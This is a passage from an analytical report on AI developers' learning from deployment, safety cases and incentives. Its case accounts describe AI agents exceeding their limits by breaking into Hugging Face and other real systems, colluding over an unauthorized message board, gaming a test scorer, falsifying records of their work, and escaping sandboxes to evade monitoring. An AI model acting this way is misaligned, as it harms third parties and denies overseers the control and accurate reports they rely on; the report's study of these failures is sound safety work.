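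Medicine also depends on learning from use. Mizrahi mentions fourth-phase trials, which follow a drug after approval to study its effects in more people and over longer periods. They are necessary because earlier trials are too small to detect rare side effects. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. A rarer side effect would show up only after the drug goes on sale. Mizrahi is therefore too harsh when he calls iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also counts against that claim. But medicine also requires a company to give evidence to a regulator, which can refuse approval, before the company sells the drug and goes on learning from its use.

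The comparison fits AI badly in some ways. A drug is a fixed substance for a stated condition, so a trial can measure whether patients get better. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer may change it every few weeks. If each change needed a full trial, the developer would introduce faults more slowly but take longer to repair them. People would also wait longer for useful products, which is a drawback of drug approval too.

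Consent is another problem. Most of a drug's direct side effects fall on the patient, who can weigh them against the benefits, but a volunteer who tests a chatbot cannot consent for the person who later receives a fraudulent message it wrote. Trials on volunteers would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares either, because testing a system able to overpower its makers would itself be the dangerous step.

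A rule modelled on the approval of medicines makes most sense for specific dangerous abilities, such as help with making a pathogen. An assessor can test for those before release, and waiting for the first case of harm would be indefensible. For a chatbot's tone or humour, the burden of such a rule would far outweigh its benefit.

### Which harms leave room to learn

OpenAI acknowledges that possible harms range from those affecting one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". Whether a developer can reasonably rely on learning from a harm after it happens depends on whether people would detect it in time, could then contain it, and could fully compensate the victims. The table places five harms on that scale, based on judgements about typical cases. Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system.

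| Harm | Detection | Containment | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Easy, because there is so much of it | Filters and bans stop most of it | Hardly needed |
| Fraud | Usual, once victims complain | Partial, since fraudsters can change tools | Possible if someone can recover or refund the money |
| Cyberattack | Often late | Partial, since nobody can take back stolen data | Possible for money, not for lives lost if a hospital's systems fail |
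| Pathogen | Perhaps only when people fall ill | Uncertain once it spreads | Impossible for the dead |
| Loss of control | Uncertain, since the system may hide its actions | None, by definition | None if the loss is permanent and general |

Learning from deployment is almost perfectly suited to spam and fairly well suited to fraud, though refunds don't reach people who never discover the theft or who lose their savings to a scammer abroad.

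Cyberattacks are the hardest to classify because they vary so much. A developer can learn from an attack that takes a website offline for an hour. The developer may learn just as much from one that shuts down a hospital or leaves hidden access in a power company's network, but that attack harms other people and may go on harming them. The Hugging Face break-in counts as a cyberattack rather than a loss of control because people were able to stop the agents.

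If someone used an AI system to help make a pathogen, the developer might see a suspicious conversation, but the harm would happen in a laboratory it cannot see, perhaps months later. Closing the user's account would not take back the instructions the system had given. Quarantine or vaccines might keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe, but it would be unreasonable for a developer to plan on learning from one. For this harm, the evidence has to come from tests, near misses such as refused requests, and safeguards in place before release.

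Each of the three conditions can fail by itself. An employer could compensate job applicants a model marked down because of their names, but only if somebody noticed. A small, easily repaired harm can therefore continue unnoticed for years, and the developer learns nothing from it.

Developers can also make a harm easier to contain by choosing how to release a model. For example, the ability to find flaws in software is easier to contain if a developer offers it to a few hundred known customers, whose access can be withdrawn, than if the developer publishes the model's parameters. For this reason, thezvi argues that developers can responsibly be more aggressive with closed models than with open ones. Restricted access offers less protection against loss of control, because a system that can defeat its safeguards might do so while only the company's own staff are using it.

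## Failures that happen before release

A feedback loop that starts at release cannot catch harm that happens earlier, while a company is training a model, testing it or using it internally. This mattered little when models only wrote text, because a bad answer in a test hurt nobody unless the tester acted on it. Developers now train and test agents that run programs and use networks, and these agents can break into somebody's computer without the tester's help.

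Testing can also make harm more likely. To learn the most a model could do, developers often test its hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this when their agents broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. With those safeguards off, preventing harm depended heavily on how well the test environment contained the agents.

### Why long tasks are riskier

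As OpenAI noted after problems with a model built for long tasks, persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. If each action a model takes has a one-in-100,000 chance of crossing a boundary its developer has set, a chatbot that gives one reply has a 0.001% chance of doing so. An agent that takes 2,000 actions has a chance of 1 − 0.99999^2,000, or about 2%. A company that launches 10,000 such agents should expect about 200 of them to cross a boundary at least once.

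This calculation is probably too optimistic because it treats every action alike. An agent that has used up the permitted options on a hard task has only forbidden ones left to try. Agents can also share what they find, so a trick that one discovers may soon be available to hundreds.

Agents are also harder to supervise than chat models, whose users see each answer before asking for the next. Nobody reads an agent's work while it runs overnight, and a mistake in the first hour can affect everything it does in the next ten.

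### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the software could not be broken into in the specified way.

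Some agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, using it as a message board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the episode with a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

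The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions. According to METR, however, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags.

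OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives figures that support METR's emphasis on impossible tasks. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

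Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Others recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a deadline. It treated this message as permission, though no person had given any.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work because they believed the scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. This is a problem for the discovery premise, because a developer's great advantage over outsiders is its logs. The falsifications were too limited to hide the attack, but a more capable model might be able to hide one.

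METR's findings also have limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation, so OpenAI's account is the main source for both.

### Who noticed, and when

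Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which had spread through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

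Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, got little help from commercial models when it tried to work out what had happened. Their safeguards against attackers blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The attacking agents, meanwhile, had run with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face added that the blocked requests were not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

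On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's staff traced an alert about their own network to the agents, which had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up, and the companies realized they might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day.

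The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI's alert came, and the alert concerned a different target. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to find out. Hugging Face might then have told OpenAI, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. On 12 May, during training, an agent posted the first message on an earlier board, asking others for a missing file. By late May agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw one do so and use the board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

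A week later the agents' heavy activity knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. The leaders handling the outage had not known about the message board or grasped what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees, and concedes that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response". The discovery premise is about seeing failures, and people at OpenAI did see this one, but their observations did not reach anyone who both understood them and could stop the tests.

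The July repair also fixed the particular flaw but did not address the behaviour. That may have been a reasonable response to an outage, but the model that led the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication and probing of its systems had become more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded the probing. Training can strengthen a fault that nobody has noticed, whereas a fault in a finished product stays much the same until somebody repairs it.

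### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack, stopped work on models derived from it and disabled ExploitGym. It began isolating its research systems more strictly and training agents to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. It also paused some training, which set back its research.

The most important change may be to monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal programming work, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring in all training and testing where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

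OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using lessons from the attack. It is also unclear how staff would have responded to the alert, given what they did on 27 June. The 30-minute rule is meant to settle how they respond, and it may be more useful than the monitor.

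The safeguards OpenAI had developed for its customers might also have prevented much of this, but OpenAI left them out of the tests. In later tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Some safeguards would have defeated the purpose of measuring raw ability, but monitors that read a model's reasoning could have been used without interfering with that measurement.

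The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring at this scale takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI has not said how much of its total computing it now monitors, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown.

### Other cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

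The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on, accessing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly concluding that the internet it was using was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model behaved best, but it warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

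A fourth case came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. According to Anthropic's later assessment, its first search missed the transcripts that showed this, and staff found them while gathering material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing more.

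| Case | Date | Who found it | Delay before those affected were told | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use accounts on four other services | July | OpenAI, while reviewing the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI was still notifying service owners on 28 July | Tighter limits on network access |
| Claude models break into three organizations | Earliest in April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | At least 88 days for the earliest; notices sent on 27 July | Halt to cyber tests, review of old transcripts |
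| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system | January | Anthropic, in August | More than six months | Wider search of transcripts |

The delay was also long in a case involving Australia's Medicare portal. On 10 September, the government received a report of access that happened on 18 June, 84 days earlier.

Most of the delay in Anthropic's first three cases came before discovery. The company already had the transcripts from when the tests ran. Once it started looking, it found the incidents in two days and sent the notices three days later. Anthropic concedes that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly and watched the tests as they happened.

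Hugging Face may also have waited some time to hear about an earlier episode. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and run a small program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI described the episode publicly three months later, on 26 August, but it may have told Hugging Face privately before then. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

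The published cases are unlikely to be the only ones. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens of other incidents in which agents misbehaved, in a report covering all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation.

Moving the tests elsewhere would not by itself remove the danger. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

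### Near misses or accidents

People who trust developers to learn from experience can find much in this record to support their view. No case caused known deaths or lasting disruption. The companies published embarrassing details, and OpenAI let independent investigators read its agents' private reasoning. One company's disclosure led another to check its own tests, which is how developers are supposed to learn under Altman's comparison with aviation. The faults were also fairly ordinary, such as an open internet connection, and engineers know how to fix them. In July Anthropic judged its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

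The affected organizations have reason to see it differently. A near miss hurts nobody, but Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, so for at least part of the time their data and passwords were exposed without their knowledge. These organizations could not stop the harm by dropping a product, as customers can, because the models that harmed them were still being tested, and one was a prototype that its developer never intended to sell.

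Both views are partly right, because they answer different questions. The attacks were near misses that gave developers valuable evidence about future catastrophes while the harm was still bearable. They are less reassuring about whether developers can be left to themselves, since Hugging Face detected the largest attack before OpenAI did, and Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing records for an outside evaluator. Anthropic has also become less comfortable with its own models. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that by September the company was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5.

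OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, but added that it might be the last one we get. Nobody can know that yet, but it would be unwise to assume the next serious failure will be as visible as this one, in which agents overloaded a company's own server.

### Making the case before training

Altman said in September 2026 that companies had built the older safety frameworks around the release of finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits that description. Its risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, when the concern is that a model might get around oversight. OpenAI now asks for safety cases before major training runs.

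Safety cases, such as those Waymo makes for its software, come from industries where failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat them as arguments about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to development, which includes training, though it mainly concerns internal deployment. This extension is difficult because a developer can test a model before releasing it but not before training it, so a safety case for training has to rest on predictions and on the safeguards around the run.

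For a model that will learn to carry out long tasks with tools, a convincing case would have to establish at least five things:

1. The developer can predict roughly how capable the model will become, with a margin for error.
2. The training and test environments will contain a model of that ability, including any services its agents share.
3. If containment fails, monitors will notice and staff can stop the run before anyone outside is harmed.
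4. The rewards used in training will not strengthen the behaviour that containment is there to prevent.
5. Staff know which findings would stop the run and who has the authority to stop it.

The July attack shows that a safety case is better at exposing a missing safeguard than at proving that an existing one will hold. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, so a reviewer would probably have accepted the second claim on this list, but it would have been false because the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The third claim would have failed on inspection because the monitors did not cover these tests, and covering them would have made a large difference. The fifth claim also looks weak, given the confusion in June over when to stop.

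A case made before training also goes out of date as the model learns. The probing at OpenAI increased during a run, so a developer that checked only at the start would have missed the increase. For Astra, OpenAI has introduced an alignment test that the model must pass before more of the company's staff can use it. This is something like staged release inside the company, and it lets reviewers compare the earlier predictions with an actual model.

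Such checks matter more as companies rely on models that the public never sees. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models for much of their research. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. These informal estimates may be far too high. Even so, customers cannot report faults in a model they cannot use, however long the company's staff have been using it.

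Most of the reviewers are still insiders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders judges whether safeguards are adequate and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. The committee can question management more independently, but it is part of the organization whose plans it reviews.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team was getting access like that of employees. The team's six members can publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These terms were clearly better than those for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For that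 review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report and gave the company a veto over publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

The redactions can still be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR also can't block a training run. If its staff thought a planned run was unsafe, they could warn the public, but Anthropic would still decide whether to start it.

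## Whether companies have reason to find, report and fix failures

Anthropic makes the final decisions about its own training runs, so the safety of its systems depends heavily on how careful it wants to be. The motive premise is that developers want to be careful enough without anyone forcing them. They have strong reasons to find and fix failures that harm paying customers who notice the harm, but much weaker reasons when the harm falls on strangers.

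### Who pays for a failure

If a bank uses an AI agent to reconcile its accounts and the agent deletes records, the bank will notice, and it may sue the developer or switch to another supplier. Other banks will hear about it. Zuckerberg is right that a lab selling to customers like these has to take alignment seriously.

Customers are less help when they like the fault, as many did when GPT-4o flattered them, and competition can make this worse. In December 2025, as Google was catching up, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two answers.

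Signals of that kind had helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April, and Tangermann worried that it would happen again. OpenAI had begun adding tests for sycophancy by then, so it may well have avoided repeating the mistake. But a leaderboard built on first impressions rewards pleasing answers, whether or not they are reliable.

Victims of AI-enabled fraud usually aren't the developer's customers, so the developer's incentive to protect them has to come from the risk of legal liability or damage to its reputation. Both risks depend on someone tracing the harm back to the developer.

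### A worked example

In an invented example, a company finds a fault shortly before it plans to release a model. Fixing the fault would cause a delay that costs the company $10 million, but would prevent an expected $30 million of harm. The delay is worth it for society as a whole. But the company would bear only 20% of the harm, or $6 million, through lost customers and a damaged reputation. The other 80% is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the company. The company would lose more from the delay than from the harm, so it releases the model without fixing the fault.

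Now suppose that stricter liability raises the company's share of the harm to 50%. It would lose 15 by releasing the model, so it delays. Then a rival prepares to launch a similar product. The law and the expected harm haven't changed, but a delay would now give the rival a head start. That raises the cost of delay to 18, so the company releases the model.

A company that considers only its own losses will delay if its share of the harm, multiplied by the expected harm that the delay would prevent, is greater than the cost of the delay. If the delay would prevent an expected harm of 30, the company's share has to exceed 33% when the delay costs 10, and 60% when it costs 18.

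The rival may be weighing the same decision. Suppose it faces the same figures, and a company that delays loses 10 if both delay but 18 if it delays alone.

| Company's share of the harm | Harm it bears | If the rival also delays | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Releases | Releases |
| 50% | 15 | Delays | Releases |
| 70% | 21 | Delays | Delays |

At 20%, each company releases its model whatever the other does. At 50%, each would lose 10 if both delayed and 15 if both released, so both would be better off delaying. But neither will delay unless it can count on the other to delay too. A company in that position may sincerely want to be careful and still release a model it considers unsafe.

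Liability also gives the weakest protection against the worst harms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that labs will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could never pay for it. Suppose the expected harm of 30 is really a 1% chance of a harm of 3,000, and the company is worth 500. Even if a court held it liable for everything, it could lose no more than 500, so its expected loss is 1% of 500, or 5. That is less than the 10 a delay would cost, so the company releases the model.

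The example leaves out conscience. Some of the people who run AI companies almost certainly care about strangers for the strangers' own sake, and this leads them to act as if their company bore a larger share of the harm. But that concern varies from one chief executive to the next, so it can't be relied on across the whole industry.

### The Race to the Top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks competition can push companies towards safety as well as away from it. He calls the push towards safety the "Race to the Top". It starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and people take jobs there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

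If this works, a careless company loses recruits even when it harms people who aren't its customers. That would give companies an important further reason to find, report and fix failures, because it covers harms that customers overlook. But most of the evidence is Amodei's own account, and his company benefits from being known as the responsible one.

He also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and that the Race to the Top works best when the company setting the example is in the lead, which speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has to contribute to the acceleration it worries about if it wants the most influence on its rivals' safety.

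There are some signs that companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published such plans. But this followed a 2024 summit in Seoul at which governments secured promises from the industry, so pressure from job candidates can't be the only cause.

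Recruits and journalists can also reward only what they can see, such as a published policy. They can't see whether a company's monitors cover its internal tests. In OpenAI's case, they found out only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting publicly on what the models could do. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, so the commitments are a fair test of what companies do when their own motives are their only reason to comply.

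*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators. A company got one point for an indicator if the material it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it met that indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

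The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body for frontier systems, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may encourage good practice, but the commitments are also most relevant to the members, since a promise to protect a model's parameters, for example, means little for a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

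The average also conceals a pattern that matters more for the motive premise.

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Use a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues observe that market forces clearly encourage this reporting. Companies published much less about work that doesn't attract customers.

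Companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters from theft, with 11 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The second result is more surprising, because a company that offers a reward has good reason to advertise it.

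A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping thieves. Some scores are probably too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without the promises.

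### Admitting to failures

A company risks little by describing its model's abilities, but it can lose customers and face lawsuits if it admits that the model has broken into somebody's computer. Anthropic made such an admission in July 2026, when it could probably have kept quiet because at least two of the victims had not noticed the intrusions. This is among the best evidence that companies have reason to find, report and fix failures, even though Anthropic searched for the intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure.

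Google's record is less encouraging. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports Google's disclosure on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. It may have intended to do so anyway, but about four months had passed since the test, longer than the Australian government waited to hear about its Medicare portal.

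By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The notices came out of a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI deserves credit for a search that was bound to embarrass it, but it might have found some of these cases sooner if it had looked before the scandal. When one company's failures are front-page news, all companies take a greater risk by staying silent about their own, because a journalist or a victim may reveal the next case first. That pressure would be much weaker in a year without such news.

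### What the safety frameworks promise

The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit deal with more severe risks than most of the White House commitments. In them, companies explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks, and sometimes when they would stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and who is responsible.

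Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers accept that these standards are harsh for a young industry, and they scored only what the documents commit companies to, which may be less than the companies do. A more telling figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion. That is three times the median.

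That gap is a rough test of the Race to the Top. If companies readily copied one another's good practices, most of them would score close to 54%. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. There, the best practices combined would score 75%, while the median is 20%. Governance practices are also the easiest to copy, because appointing a risk officer or internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Companies may catch up in time, but so far they have copied the idea of a framework much more readily than its most demanding parts.

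Much of the language also lets companies decide later. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to lower theirs. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

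Vague promises can be prudent for a company. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, so promising less reduces the risk of a fine.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2025, its safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Amodei delayed the launch by almost a week for tests and found the decision painful.

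The tests suggested that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, so Anthropic released it. The company had taken its policy seriously under pressure, but it never had to choose between keeping its pledge and releasing the model. A week's delay was painful, and a pause of several months would have been a much harder test of its commitment.

Anthropic dropped the pledge a year later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The overall risk depends on all developers, and if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop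 training AI models". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself unless regulators acted.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets public safety goals for itself, which it calls "not hard commitments", and promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An appendix adds commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

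The change has some advantages. If a company would break a promise under pressure, it is better not to make it, because other people may rely on it. Conditional commitments also suit a company in the middle row of the table above, which would delay if it could count on its rival to do the same. And the risk reports give outsiders something to criticize every few months, whereas outsiders learn little from a pledge to pause until it applies.

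However, Anthropic's reasoning is less convincing than its honesty. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge before anyone had forced it to choose, so Thomas goes too far in writing that the competitive structure left the company no choice. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could also make Anthropic's argument, and if they all believe this about themselves, none of them will pause.

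Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, cited competition as its reason for no longer promising unconditionally to stop. This is the most important point for the premise that companies have reason to find, report and fix failures. If Anthropic's motives were not enough to maintain that promise, it is hard to see why a less cautious company's would be.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Later in the year, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models and presented this as their own decision.

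| Company | What it held back | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks, announced in August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Training of some unreleased models | Several weeks, announced by early September | Incidents in its cybersecurity tests |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model reached the internet |
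| OpenAI | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first three came after something had gone wrong. They are good evidence that a company will give something up to repair a failure it knows about, especially when the public knows too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares Anthropic's pause with OpenAI's. Anthropic's pause also gives some support to the Race to the Top, because the second company to disclose such a pause did so soon after the first.

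OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September, its second pause in three months, after one used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed what it found and reported that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

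So the pause was useful, but OpenAI had been training its most capable models in environments with those weaknesses, and it searched this hard only after an escape. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

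The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of motive, because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. KTVU reports that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. No customer had complained, and no court could have held OpenAI liable for a product it had not released. OpenAI must have lost some revenue, but it is unclear how much, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The company gave up one version and a few weeks rather than its place in the market.

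### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The National reports that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

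Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead.

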